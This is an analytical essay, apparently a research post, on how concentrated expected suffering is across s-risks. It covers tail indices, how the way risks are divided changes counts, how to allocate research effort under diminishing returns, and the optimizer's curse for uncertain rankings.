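The exponent s is the reciprocal of the tail index. In a list of N risks with tail index a and smallest size m, about N × (m/x)ᵃ risks are larger than x. Setting this number equal to i gives the approximate size of the risk ranked i, m × (N/i)^(1/a), so size is proportional to 1/i^(1/a). Economists use the same relation to estimate the tail of wealth from lists of rich people. *Evidence for Power-law tail of the Wealth Distribution in India* reports that wealth in a 2004 list was proportional to 1/rank^1.08, which corresponds to a tail index of 0.92.

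The table gives the number of top-ranked risks needed to hold half of the expected harm (own derivation, larger numbers rounded).

| Tail index a | Weight of the risk ranked i | Out of 100 | Out of 10,000 | Out of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1/i^0.67 | 20 | 1,400 | 128,000 |
| 1.16 (the "80/20 rule") | 1/i^0.86 | 12 | 350 | 16,700 |
| 1 | 1/i | 8 | 75 | 749 |
| 0.9 | 1/i^1.11 | 5 | 21 | 55 |
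| 0.67 | 1/i^1.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1/i² | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The rows above and below an index of 1 differ because of how quickly the largest risk grows. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* shows that the largest of N values drawn from a power law with index a grows roughly as N^(1/a). With an index of 1.5, making the list 100 times longer makes the largest risk about 22 times as big and the total harm about 100 times as big, so the largest risk's share drops to roughly a fifth of what it was. With an index of 0.5, both become about 10,000 times as big, so the share stays the same.

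When the index a is above 1, the number of risks that account for half of the harm therefore grows in proportion to N once the list is long enough. Setting the top share from the Pareto formula equal to one half gives the limiting fraction of risks, 2^(−a/(a−1)), which is 1 in 8 for an index of 1.5. A formula in *On the Statistical Physics of Wealth Distribution* (2025) gives an index of 1.16 for the 80/20 rule. Under this rule, the top 20 percent hold 80 percent of the total, the top fifth of those hold 80 percent of that, and so on. After three steps, 0.8 percent of the members hold 51 percent of the total.

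Short lists need a much larger fraction than this, such as 12 risks out of 100 under the 80/20 rule, because they usually lack the very rare, very large risks that make up so much of the total in a long list. Multiplying the size of a short list by a top share from the Pareto formula therefore underestimates the number of risks needed.

Baumann's preferred model, the lognormal, behaves like a Pareto distribution with an index above 1, in that the number of risks that account for half of the harm grows in proportion to the list. This is true for any fixed σ, the standard deviation of the logarithm of harm, even when σ is large. In a large list, these risks are the ones more than σ standard deviations above the centre on the logarithmic scale. They make up 2.3 percent of the list when σ is 2 and 0.13 percent when σ is 3 (own derivation).

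An index below 1 allows a few risks to dominate, but it has to be well below 1 for them to dominate lists of every length. With an index of 0.9, the number of risks needed to account for half of the harm rises to about 290 as the list grows, and then levels off. For five risks to account for half of the harm in an unlimited list, the index must be at most about 0.76, and for a single risk to do so it must be below 0.58. The estimates for wars, 0.53 to 0.67, are low enough for a few wars to account for most of the deaths.

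These calculations simplify by assuming that a harm's rank determines its exact size. If the harms are random draws from a power law, the largest may be much bigger or smaller than its rank suggests. With an index of 0.5, the total in a large list averages twice the largest harm, compared with 1.64 times in the calculation above, so the single worst risk would often account for somewhat less than half of the total harm.

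More importantly, the index in the table applies to the expected harms of the listed risks, which can be evenly spread even when severity is heavy-tailed. Suppose five risks would cause 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 units of harm, with probabilities of 1 in 10, 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. The most severe risk accounts for 90 percent of the combined severity, yet each risk contributes 0.1 units of expected harm, a fifth of the total. Data on the sizes of past events can show that severity is heavy-tailed, but to count the risks that matter, a researcher also needs to know how probability falls as severity rises from one risk to the next.

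### The same harms in four lists

All of these counts require the possible harms to be divided into separate risks first. Choosing the units to count is fairly easy for words but harder for incomes. Angus Deaton, quoted by Brookings, points out that the units on tax returns are neither individuals nor households, and economists have to decide how to group the returns when marriage rates change. Researchers have much more freedom in deciding how to divide s-risks.

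Baumann (2018), in *A typology of s-risks*, uses the same three classes as the Center on Long-Term Risk (incidental, agential and natural) and divides the incidental class by motive. Markets may reward production methods that cause suffering, as factory farms do now. Evolution uses pain, so artificial systems might also learn more efficiently with negative reward signals, and the more complex ones may be able to suffer. Scientists could experiment on sentient beings, and an advanced AI system might run many simulations of minds to understand human psychology or predict what other agents will do. People might also create simulated beings for violent entertainment.

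Baumann's agential examples are sadism, hatred between groups, vengeance, large-scale war or terrorism, and threats to cause terrible outcomes if an opponent does not yield. His natural examples are that wild animal suffering could be common on many planets, or could spread from Earth through the cosmos without human help. If humans brought wild animals to other planets while making those planets habitable, Baumann would count the resulting suffering as incidental. He finds natural s-risks less worrying than the other kinds, partly because astronomers have found no sign of life elsewhere.

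To see how the division affects the count, suppose, with invented numbers, that agential s-risks account for 60 percent of the expected harm, incidental ones for 36 percent and natural ones for 4 percent. One entry in this list of three then accounts for more than half of the expected harm.

The classes can be divided into 13 mechanisms based on Baumann's examples. Five are agential (sadism, hatred, vengeance, war and threats), six are incidental (market production, learning from negative rewards, experiments, simulations for knowledge, entertainment and the spread of wild animals by humans) and two are natural. If the mechanisms within each class are equally bad, each agential one accounts for 12 percent of the harm, each incidental one for 6 percent and each natural one for 2 percent. It now takes five of the 13 mechanisms to reach half of the harm.

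Baumann also suggests sorting s-risks by whether the victims are humans, other animals or artificial minds. Dividing each agential and incidental mechanism equally among these three kinds of victims produces 35 entries, although a few combinations are far-fetched. The fourth list in the table divides only the agential mechanisms this way.

| How the list divides the same harms | Entries | Largest entry | Entries needed for half |
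|---|---|---|---|
| Three classes | 3 | The agential class, 60% | 1 |
| Mechanisms | 13 | Each agential mechanism, 12% | 5 |
| Mechanisms and victims | 35 | Each agential entry, 4% | 13 |
| Mechanisms, with victims for agential ones only | 23 | Each incidental mechanism, 6% | 10 |

These lists all describe the same future, but someone could use the first to argue that a single risk dominates, or the third to argue that the harm is widely spread.

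The fourth list also changes the ranking. Agential s-risks still account for 60 percent of the harm, but the top six entries are all incidental s-risks, because the list divides the agential mechanisms more finely. Real lists could easily have this problem. People who study a subject closely tend to draw more distinctions within it, so the most researched risks may appear as many small entries, while a risk that nobody has examined appears as one large entry.

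Grouping actual disasters by type can also change their ranking. Chernobyl is the costliest single disaster in Downey's data, at $775 billion. But three of the next four are the Tōhoku, Great Hanshin and Sichuan earthquakes, which together cost $948 billion, so earthquakes as a class rank above Chernobyl. The list also describes the Tōhoku disaster as a case of radioactive contamination. Grouping it with Chernobyl instead would bring the total for contamination to $1,199 billion from only two events.

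Dividing known risks also affects the count differently from discovering new ones. Suppose the i-th largest of 100 risks has a weight of 1/i, so that the top 8 account for half of the harm. If someone divides each risk into ten equal parts, the list has 1,000 entries and it takes 71 of them to reach half. The share stays at 7 or 8 percent. If researchers instead find 900 smaller risks that continue the same pattern, it takes only 24 of the 1,000, or 2.4 percent (own arithmetic). So knowing that the tail is heavy and that the list has 1,000 risks is not enough to determine how many of them matter.

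The same class can reasonably be divided in more than one way. *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* covers agents who would destroy the world if they had the technology, a narrower group than Baumann's agential class and not necessarily a source of s-risks. Earlier work sorted such agents by identity and motive. The chapter instead proposes sorting them by four possible goals: killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilisation, setting off global violence, or causing human extinction. Goals and motives vary largely independently, so sorting by both would give four entries for each motive.

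The probability of a risk also depends on how finely the risks are divided. The Center for Reducing Suffering observes that each dystopian scenario may be highly unlikely while the probability of some s-risk is not negligible. For example, if there are 100 independent scenarios, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000, the chance that at least one occurs is 9.5 percent (own arithmetic). Someone who considers the scenarios one at a time could dismiss all of them, even if they would not dismiss the group.

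### Which risks belong together

Dividing risks into classes is useful for choosing research if the members of each class respond to the same research or the same remedy. In the list of 35, each agential entry accounts for 4 percent of the expected harm. A project that halves the harm from one entry removes 2 percent of the total, while a project that halves the harm from all 15 agential entries removes 30 percent. If a project of the second kind is possible, its planners can treat agential s-risks as one problem. If not, the 15 entries are separate problems, and their combined 60 percent share is a poor guide to what any one project could achieve.

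The right division can therefore vary from one project to another. Better storm forecasts would help with nearly all of the 49 tropical cyclones on Downey's list, so a meteorologist can reasonably treat them as one risk. An engineer who builds flood defences for New Orleans can protect only that city, and needs a list divided by location. Legal protection for artificial minds might reduce the incidental s-risks from experiments, simulations and entertainment together, but it would not reduce the risk to wild animals that people take to other planets.

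A set of 135 sources of suffering makes a broad agenda only if the sources need many different kinds of work. Vinding stresses that the richest 1 percent are a diverse group because they made their money in many industries, and he expects the worst sources of suffering to be similarly diverse. But how much that diversity matters depends on the intervention. It hardly matters for a wealth tax, which can reach a software founder and an oil heir alike, but someone who wanted to stop large fortunes from arising would have to study one industry after another.

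Some overlap between classes is hard to avoid. Baumann notes that extreme conflict tends to reinforce sadism, group hatred and the desire for vengeance. If a war leads to sadistic acts on a huge scale, the harm could be listed under war or sadism, but counting it under both would exaggerate the total. Again, it is best to list the harm where a remedy would work. If preventing the war would have prevented the cruelty, the harm belongs under war, at least for someone deciding whether to study war.

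A claim that a few s-risks hold most of the expected suffering must therefore specify what counts as one risk and how many there are, and it holds only if the tail is heavy enough for that number. If the expected harms of the 13 mechanisms drawn from Baumann's examples were proportional to 1/i, where i is a mechanism's rank from worst to least bad, the worst three would hold 58 percent of the total. A focus that is narrow in absolute terms would then fit the distribution of harm. If there were 1,000 mechanisms with a tail index of 1.5, it would take the worst 158 to reach half (own arithmetic). Vinding's argument is compatible with both cases.

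The short list looks natural partly because it includes only risks people have already thought of. Baumann calls his examples informed guesses and compares today's forecasters to medieval scholars, who could hardly have anticipated the atomic bomb. He writes that all of his examples together might make up only a small fraction of s-risks. So a researcher could be right that three of the 13 known mechanisms are much worse than the other ten, and all 13 together could still account for only a small part of the expected harm.

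## How to divide effort among unequal risks

Effort does the most good where one more unit, such as a year of research, prevents the most harm. Economists call the harm prevented by that unit the marginal value of effort. It depends on the size of the risk, its tractability (how readily effort reduces it) and how much work others have already done. Knowing the correct expected harm of every risk is therefore not enough to choose which one to study, because the largest may be one that nobody knows how to reduce or that hundreds of people already study.

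### Size and tractability

In *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?*, Baumann says that we should ideally work out how much suffering each possible action would prevent, averaged over all scenarios by probability. He concedes that this is often infeasible, so he accepts rules of thumb such as focusing on worst cases. That rule could fail if, as he suggests, the worst scenarios are so bad because they are hard to improve. Suppose a large scenario accounts for 10,000 units of expected harm and a year of research removes 0.001 percent of it, while a small one accounts for 500 units and a year of research removes 0.1 percent. The year of research would then prevent 0.1 units of harm if spent on the large scenario and 0.5 if spent on the small one.

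Baumann offers this only as a possibility. It is plausible for a dictatorship that nobody can remove, because the suffering there lasts as long as nobody can end it. But preventing such a regime might be fairly easy, and research done now would mostly aim at that.

*Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* (2022) argues that differences in tractability rarely offset very large differences in size. It defines tractability as the share of a problem that would be solved by doubling the effort spent on it, and takes 10 percent as typical. A problem ten times less tractable than that would need ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the effort, for the same progress. A problem ten times more tractable than the typical one would be solved by a single doubling. Few problems that people seriously consider fall outside this roughly hundredfold range. If expected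 suffering varies by a factor of a million between scenarios, which Baumann does not rule out, size would usually matter more than tractability.

The argument has exceptions, which may include distant s-risks. It does not apply when nobody has a plan for working on the problem, which is why physicists don't research teleportation. *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs* (2025), a critique of quick estimates based on importance, tractability and neglectedness, adds that people alive today may be able to influence only a tiny part of a broad and speculative problem.

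The critique also shows how someone could exploit the hundredfold rule. For example, someone could take a project to vaccinate 100 people and define the problem to include another 100,000 people in a war zone who are extremely hard to reach. The problem's size grows about a thousandfold, the amount of existing work hardly changes, and under the rule tractability can fall by a factor of 100 at most. The project now looks at least ten times better, although the money would still go to the same 100 people. Anyone who can choose how to divide up s-risks can inflate a project's value this way by accident.

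### The best division of a budget

Let wᵢ be the weight of risk i, meaning its expected harm adjusted for tractability, and let xᵢ be the effort spent on it. A function f describes how much of a risk a given effort removes. Someone with a total budget B then wants to choose the xᵢ so as to maximise

w₁f(x₁) + w₂f(x₂) + w₃f(x₃) + …, where x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + … = B

This treats the weights as known, and assumes that work on one risk does nothing for the others. If returns diminish, f is concave: it rises ever more slowly as x grows. At the best division, moving a little effort from one risk to another gains nothing, so wᵢ × f′(xᵢ) must be the same for every risk that receives any effort. (f′ is the slope of f, the gain from the next unit.)

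With logarithmic returns, f(x) = ln x and the slope is 1/x. The ratio wᵢ/xᵢ must then be equal across risks, so each risk receives effort in proportion to its weight. A more general family is

f(x) = x^(1−η)/(1−η)

whose slope is x^(−η). Here the best effort is proportional to wᵢ^(1/η). The parameter η measures how quickly returns diminish. When the effort on a risk doubles, the value of the next unit falls to 71 percent of what it was if η is 0.5, and to 25 percent if η is 2. Returns are linear when η is 0, and the logarithm fills the gap at η = 1.

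The table applies this to 100 risks with weights of 1/i, the pattern of word frequencies (own arithmetic).

| Returns | Top risk's share of the budget | Top ten risks | Bottom fifty risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (η = 0) | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Square root (η = 0.5) | 61% | 95% | 0.6% |
| Logarithmic (η = 1) | 19% | 56% | 13% |
| Steeper (η = 2) | 5% | 27% | 31% |

The harm is equally concentrated in every row. Even someone who knew the exact distribution of harm could defend spending anywhere from 5 to 100 percent of the budget on the largest risk.

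In this model, the best division of effort depends as much on the shape of returns as on the tail. If the weights are 1/i^s, the best efforts are proportional to 1/i^(s/η), so doubling s has the same effect as halving η. With weights of 1/i² and η = 2, the top risk accounts for 61 percent of the harm but should receive 19 percent of the budget. With a tail index of 1.5 and η = 0.5, it should receive 34 percent of the budget despite accounting for 9 percent of the harm (own arithmetic).

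Baumann's suggestion affects the weights. If the i-th largest risk has expected harm proportional to 1/i and tractability proportional to √i, the largest risk is ten times harder to reduce than the hundredth. The weights are then 1/√i, and under logarithmic returns the top risk's share of the budget falls from 19 to 5 percent. If tractability were inversely proportional to expected harm, all the weights would be equal, and a heavy tail would give no reason to favour the largest risk.

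### How fast returns to research diminish

The mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt made the case for logarithmic returns in a series of essays for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute around 2014. He began with a single problem that needs a fixed but unknown amount of work. Until people have done that much, they get nothing. If they have no idea even of the order of magnitude, it is reasonable to think the difficulty as likely to lie between 10 and 100 years of work as between 100 and 1,000. When the difficulty could lie anywhere from x to y, the chance of success by the time they have spent z is

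ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

Each doubling of effort therefore adds the same chance of success. If a problem could take anywhere from 10 to 10,000 researcher-years, each doubling adds 10 percentage points. Before work begins, the chance of finding the solution in the hundredth researcher-year is 0.14 percent, and in the thousandth it is 0.014 percent. After 1,000 researcher-years without success, researchers can rule out that the problem needed less work, which raises the chance for the next researcher-year to 0.043 percent (own arithmetic).

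Cotton-Barratt conjectured that the best policy for a set of problems with known benefits and unknown difficulty is to work on all of them in parallel, with effort proportional to the benefits. The allocation model gives the same answer if the plausible difficulties span the same range for every problem and the effort on each problem falls within that range.

He then extended the argument to whole fields. If a field has about the same number of problems at each order of magnitude of difficulty, solving each group takes ten times as much effort as solving the group below it and yields roughly the same benefit, so returns are again logarithmic. This requires that difficulty and benefit are unrelated, which Baumann doubts for s-risks. It also requires that the benefits are not too heavy-tailed. If one discovery is worth far more than the next best, returns jump when somebody makes it, and a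 smooth curve describes them poorly.

Some of Cotton-Barratt's own simulations don't show logarithmic returns. One had 100 equally valuable problems, each 5 percent harder than the last, with researchers working on all the unsolved ones at once. When total effort rose from 1,000 to 2,000 units, the value of the next unit fell by a factor of 1.4, which corresponds to an η of about 0.5, instead of the factor of 2 that logarithmic returns imply. With 200 problems the factor was 1.9. He suspects that the slower decline is an artefact, because the model runs out of problems while researchers in real fields tend to find new ones.

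Some historical evidence fits logarithmic returns. Cotton-Barratt cites the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who argued in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries arrive at a steady rate while resources grow exponentially. New drug approvals in the United States follow a similar pattern, although the exhaustion of easy discoveries may not be the only cause. But when Roland Wagner-Döbler compared the number of first-rate contributors to a field with the total number, he found a logarithmic relation only in mature fields. In young fields, the number of first-rate contributors grew with the square root of the total. It is unclear how well such counts measure progress. Research on s-risks is probably a young field, so if the counts are a good measure, the top risk in the example should receive 61 percent of the budget instead of 19.

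Another way to estimate η is to look at the opportunities within one cause. *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* assumes that people take the best opportunities first and that their cost-effectiveness follows a Pareto distribution with index α. The money needed to fund every opportunity with cost-effectiveness above q is then proportional to q^(−α), so the value of the next dollar is proportional to total spending to the power −1/α, and η = 1/α. The same post reports that Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, used an η of 0.375 for the charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell, and assumes logarithmic returns by default elsewhere. With an η of 0.375, the top risk in the example would get 78 percent of the budget (own arithmetic). In the comments, Cotton-Barratt found the Pareto model natural where there are very many slightly useful ways to spend money, but still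 preferred his own model for research breakthroughs.

This result means that a heavy tail across risks favours concentrating effort on the largest, while a heavy tail among the opportunities within each risk favours spreading it out, because the first few projects on any risk are much better than the rest. If a is the tail index across risks and α is the index within each of them, the best effort on the risk ranked i is proportional to 1/i^(α/a). When the two indices are equal, the top risk of 100 receives 19 percent of the effort, however heavy the tails are (own derivation).

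Returns can also diminish faster than logarithmically. *Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning* points out that if lines of inquiry differ in promise by many orders of magnitude, a thinker who takes the best ones first can make only bounded progress, however long they continue. Bounded progress corresponds to an η above 1 and a top share below 19 percent. The evidence therefore does not settle even whether the largest risk should get most of the budget.

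### When a little work achieves almost nothing

In all of these curves the first unit of effort is the most valuable, but in practice later units are often worth more. A researcher who moves to a new risk may need years to learn the subject before contributing anything. A field may need several specialists before they can check each other's work, and a larger group can divide the work between, say, a historian, a modeller and a lawyer. Where returns increase in this way, splitting a budget among several risks achieves less than concentrating it on one.

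Bobtcheff, Gollier and Zeckhauser (2007), in *Resource Allocation When Projects Have Ranges of Increasing Returns*, study projects whose returns first increase and then diminish, giving an S-shaped curve. They cite evidence that a firm's chance of obtaining a patent follows such a curve as its research spending rises. They prove that the whole budget should go to one project if the budget is no larger than the amount at which any project reaches its highest benefit per unit of money.

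In one of their examples, an investor with a growing budget should specialise first and diversify later. The investor chooses between two identical projects, each of which reaches its full benefit at a budget of 1. Up to a total of 1, the investor should fund only one project. Between 1 and 1.225, the best split is unequal, and the favoured project's funding falls from 1 to about 0.61 as the total grows. Above 1.225, the best split is equal.

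A fixed learning time for each risk can produce the same switch on its own. Suppose all the risks are equally bad, and y productive years on any one of them bring a benefit of ln(1 + y). A team with 12 researcher-years does best to study three risks if each takes 2 years to learn, but only one if each takes 5 years. A field with 120 researcher-years and the same 5-year learning time should cover 13 (own arithmetic). A small team can therefore be right to specialise even when harm isn't heavy-tailed.

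Uncertainty weakens the case for increasing returns. In Cotton-Barratt's single problem, returns increase in the most extreme way, since work achieves nothing until the last year. But nobody knows which year will be the last, so the expected returns diminish. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Selecting the appropriate model for diminishing returns* (2017) similarly argues that a donor who is unsure when a charity will run out of useful things to fund should expect the value of donations to decline smoothly rather than drop at a cut-off.

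The smoothing works only if the uncertainty is wide enough. A comment on *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* gives the example of a Covid-19 vaccine. Raising spending from $1 million to $2 million would have achieved almost nothing directly, because distributing doses to billions of people was bound to cost far more. An increase from $100 billion to $200 billion would have made an appreciable difference. Early work can still be valuable if it attracts later spending, but the vaccine was going to attract that money anyway. For a neglected risk, a first report may do more good by persuading others to work on the risk than through its findings.

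### One researcher and a whole field

One person usually does too little work on a risk to change the value of further work on it by much. Her returns are therefore nearly constant, so she does best to put all her time into the best opportunity, which may not be the largest risk. This ignores the effort of learning a new area when she switches.

Suppose a field covers four risks and returns are logarithmic. The last column gives the benefit of one more researcher, which is the risk's weight times ln((n + 1)/n), where n is the number of people already working on it (own arithmetic).

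| Risk | Weight | Researchers now | Benefit of one more |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 300 | 0.0033 |
| B | 1/2 | 100 | 0.0050 |
| C | 1/3 | 50 | 0.0066 |
| D | 1/10 | 2 | 0.0405 |

A newcomer does about 12 times as much good on D as on A, although A is ten times as large. The first 13 newcomers should all choose D. The fourteenth should choose C, because D then has 15 researchers and another would do less good there than on C. If people choose in turn and can see what the others are doing, they will gradually bring the field close to the best division, even though each of them studies only one risk.

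The process can go wrong if newcomers do not know what the others are choosing. If 50 people read the table on the same day and all choose D, it ends up with 52 researchers, and one more would add only 0.0019, less than on any other risk. Increasing returns also make coordination harder. A person who starts alone on an unstudied risk may achieve nothing, while ten who start together might found a useful field, so each has reason to wait for the others. The Centre for Effective Altruism sees some value in simple funding targets because they make coordination easier. If one charity says it needs $5 million and another $2 million, donors can give in a ratio of 5 to 2 without calculating marginal returns.

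Large funders' own spending can change the marginal value of a cause, so they have more reason to spread their money. Oehlsen (2024), in *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization*, describes how Open Philanthropy, where she was managing director, tries to move money between causes until the last dollar does as much good in one as in another. She shows how uneven existing spending can be by comparing lead exposure and HIV/AIDS, which each kill about 0.9 million people a year. Philanthropists and aid agencies spend $10–15 million a year on lead and about $10 billion on HIV/AIDS. If returns were logarithmic and the two problems were otherwise equal, an extra dollar would do 670 to 1,000 times as much good against lead (own arithmetic).

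The true ratio is surely different. Today's deaths understate the size of the HIV/AIDS problem, because many more people would die without the $10 billion. Estimates of deaths from lead range from 0.9 to 5.5 million a year, but even a sixfold error is small compared with the several-hundredfold gap in spending. Oehlsen stresses that the comparison does not measure tractability, which needs its own evidence. There is some evidence that lead exposure is tractable. After researchers and the government of Bangladesh acted against turmeric coloured with lead chromate, the share of contaminated samples fell from 47 percent in 2019 to zero in 2021.

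It is easy to overstate how neglected a risk is. *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs* warns against defining a problem broadly when measuring its size but narrowly when counting existing work. In the table, D might have only two researchers who use its name, while 40 others study it as part of a different subject. One more person would then add 0.0024 instead of 0.0405, and D would go from the best choice to the worst. This is a practical worry for s-risks, because a historian of dictatorship or a specialist in arms control may be reducing the chance of one without having heard the term.

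The number of risks that the field as a whole should study depends on its budget. Take 100 risks with weights of 1/i again, and suppose that x researcher-years on a risk bring a benefit of ln(1 + x) times its weight, so that the first year of work halves the marginal value of further work. A risk that nobody studies then has a benefit of zero, whereas ln x would give minus infinity, so the best plan may leave out the smallest risks. The last three columns compare simple plans with the best possible one (own derivation).

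| Budget in researcher-years | Risks worth studying | Top risk's share under the best plan | Top risk only | Top three only | All 100 equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 7% |
| 10 | 6 | 55% | 82% | 99% | 17% |
| 100 | 32 | 32% | 57% | 82% | 44% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 21% | 40% | 63% | 72% |

With 10 researcher-years, studying only the top three of the 100 risks loses almost none of the possible benefit. With 1,000, it loses more than a third, because the easy work on those three runs out early while the other 97 get no attention. In his essay for the Center for Reducing Suffering, Vinding gives the easy work available on many different risks as a reason to prefer a broad approach even when harm is heavy-tailed. He claims only that a broad strategy may prevent more suffering than one aimed at the top three percent. In this example, whether it does depends on the budget,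 even with the same distribution of harm.

Studying more risks also helps little unless researchers divide their effort according to the risks' weights. With 100 researcher-years, dividing the time equally among all the risks achieves less than spending all of it on the largest one. A field that grows from 10 researcher-years to 1,000 should go from studying six risks to studying all 100, but most of its new members could still spend their whole careers on a single risk.

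## Choosing when the ranking of risks is uncertain

In his essay for the Center for Reducing Suffering, Vinding compares choosing a risk to study with drawing one of a hundred tickets in the hope of getting the longest. If people are mostly speculating about how long each ticket is, they probably won't draw the longest, and he considers this a reason against a very narrow focus.

His conclusion needs another step. Suppose only the longest ticket wins, one ticket has a 5 percent chance of being the longest, and each of the other 99 has a chance of about 1 percent. The favoured ticket will probably lose, but it is still the best choice for someone who can pick only one. Uncertainty still matters, because it changes how large the favoured ticket's lead is likely to be, and because examining the tickets more closely may be worth the time.

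### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that people who pick the option with the highest estimated value should expect its true value to be lower than the estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average. To see why, call the option with the highest estimate A and the truly best option B. A's estimate is at least as high as B's, and A's true value is no higher than B's, so A's estimate exceeds its true value by at least as much as B's does. Since B's estimate is right on average, A's is on average either right or too high.

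The argument also applies to a list of risks, with expected harm in place of value. The top risk ranks first partly because its expected harm is high and partly because an error made the estimate too high.

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) works through Smith and Winkler's simplest example, in which all options have the same true value and the estimates have independent normal errors. On average, the highest of three estimates is 0.85 standard deviations too high, and the highest of ten is 1.54. For a hundred tickets of equal length, the figure would be 2.5 (own arithmetic).

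The overestimate is smaller when the options' true values are further apart. If the true values of three options are one standard deviation apart, the highest estimate belongs to the best option 73 percent of the time and is on average 0.54 standard deviations too high. If they are two standard deviations apart, the figures are 92 percent and 0.21. The overestimates are from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction, because a simulation error made them much smaller in the original paper.

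Errors that all the options share do less damage. Smith and Winkler mention plans for developing an oil field that all rely on one estimate of how much oil is there. If that estimate is wrong, all the plans look better or worse together. A wrong guess about how many sentient beings the future will contain could shift the estimates for many s-risks in the same way, whereas a wrong guess about how often dictators are sadistic would shift the estimates for only a few.

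*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post by the statistician Andrew Gelman, stresses that the curse is a mistake in the forecast of how well the choice will turn out. The choice itself may still be good. When all the errors are about the same size, correcting the estimates brings them closer together without changing their order.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior expectation about options of that kind. If true values vary around a known average with standard deviation σ, and the errors have standard deviation τ, then in the normal case

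corrected estimate = average + σ²/(σ² + τ²) × (estimate − average)

When σ and τ are equal, the corrected estimate lies halfway between the original and the average. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd and colleagues, 2026) tested a method of this family in simulations and on real evaluations at Meta. The method reduced bias more than existing methods, even when its assumptions were substantially wrong. A company with many similar evaluations can check its estimates against one another. Nobody has a comparable record for s-risks, so it is hard to answer Ben-Haim's objection that the probability distributions used in the Bayesian remedy have to come from somewhere.

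### How much harm an uncertain ranking captures

Even with guessed values of σ and τ, the formula shows how quickly errors reduce the benefit of studying only a few risks. Suppose the natural logarithm of each risk's expected harm follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ = 2. Analysts estimate each logarithm with an independent normal error of standard deviation τ, then study the 1 percent of risks they rank highest. An error of one standard deviation makes an estimate of expected harm wrong by a factor of 7 when τ is 2, and by a factor of 55 when τ is 4.

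The estimated logarithms have a standard deviation of √(σ² + τ²), which is larger than σ because the errors spread them out. The top fraction p of the list begins z of these standard deviations above the centre, with z = 2.33 for the top 1 percent. To find the harm above that point, weight each risk by its true harm, as in the lognormal top-share formula. The weighting moves the true logarithms up by σ². It moves the estimates up by the same amount, since the errors are independent of the harm. In units of the estimates' standard deviation, this shift is σ²/√(σ² + τ²), so the top fraction of the list holds a share of

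S = Φ(σ²/√(σ² + τ²) − z)

Without error, S is Φ(2 − 2.33), or 37 percent. With τ = 2, the shift is 4/2.83 = 1.41 and S falls to 18 percent. With τ = 4, the shift is 4/4.47 = 0.89 and S falls to 8 percent. The second column of the table shows what analysts would believe if they took their estimates at face value (own arithmetic).

| Standard deviation of error | Share the top 1% seems to hold | Share it really holds | Part of the list needed to cover half the harm |
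|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 37% | 2.3% |
| 1 | 46% | 30% | 3.7% |
| 2 | 69% | 18% | 7.9% |
| 4 | 98% | 8% | 19% |

Worse estimates make harm look more concentrated, while the top-ranked risks account for less of the actual harm. So if a few risks have much higher estimates than the rest, harm may be concentrated, or the estimates may be poor. With τ = 2, only about 27 percent of the risks that analysts place in the top 1 percent belong there, and with τ = 4, about 10 percent do.

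When τ = 2, a risk that barely makes the top 1 percent has an estimate 720 times that of the median risk. Risks with that estimate have an average true harm 73 times the median, and half of them have a true harm below 27 times the median (own arithmetic).

The formula also supplies the step missing from Vinding's tickets, which is that uncertainty affects the choice of risks in the same way as a thinner tail. With τ = 2, the top share is the same as in a perfectly known lognormal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.41. If returns to research are logarithmic, the top-ranked 1 percent of risks should get 18 percent of the budget instead of 37. If returns are constant, the single risk with the highest corrected estimate should still get the whole budget, even if the ranking is very unreliable.

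A heavier tail makes the ranking more robust to error. Under the 80/20 rule, the true worst 1 percent of risks account for 53 percent of the harm, and the 1 percent that analysts rank highest account for 39 percent with τ = 2 and 23 percent with τ = 4 (own arithmetic). The largest risks in such a distribution are so much larger than the rest that they often still rank near the top when estimates are off by a factor of 7.

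So far all the errors have had the same size. Now let A be a speculative risk with τ = 4 and an estimate about 3,000 times the median, and B a well-studied one with τ = 1 and an estimate 55 times the median. On the logarithmic scale, the correction reduces A's distance from the median to a fifth and B's to four fifths, so A's middle value is 5 times the median and B's is 25 times. The averages are higher, at 25 times the median for A and 37 times for B (own arithmetic), because a risk can exceed its middle value by much more than it can fall short of it. B is therefore the larger risk in expectation, although A's estimate was 55 times higher.

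The correction sometimes favours speculative risks. If both estimates had equalled the median, A's expected harm would be 5 times the median and B's only 1.5 times. The less anyone knows about a risk, the closer its expected harm should be to the average for all risks, which is 7.4 times the median in this example. A low estimate based on almost no study is therefore a poor reason to dismiss a risk.

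### Whether uncertainty narrows the gaps

Baumann gave a simpler argument for doubting that interventions differ greatly in expected impact in a post on the Center on Long-Term Risk's blog, *Uncertainty smooths out differences in impact*. Suppose an altruist's best guess is that intervention A would spare a billion beings from suffering and intervention B would spare a thousand, a millionfold gap. If there is a 10 percent chance that B would also spare a billion, its expected impact is about 100 million, and the gap shrinks to tenfold. The gap would also be tenfold if A spared 10⁵⁰ beings and B had a 10 percent chance of matching it. In general, if B has a chance q of equalling A, A can be at most 1/q times as important in expectation, so a gap of more than a hundredfold requires more than 99 percent confidence that B does not match A.

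Baumann thinks such confidence is hard to justify while people are unsure about basic facts, such as whether insects are sentient or whether we live in a multiverse. He applies this argument to cause areas and future scenarios as well as interventions.

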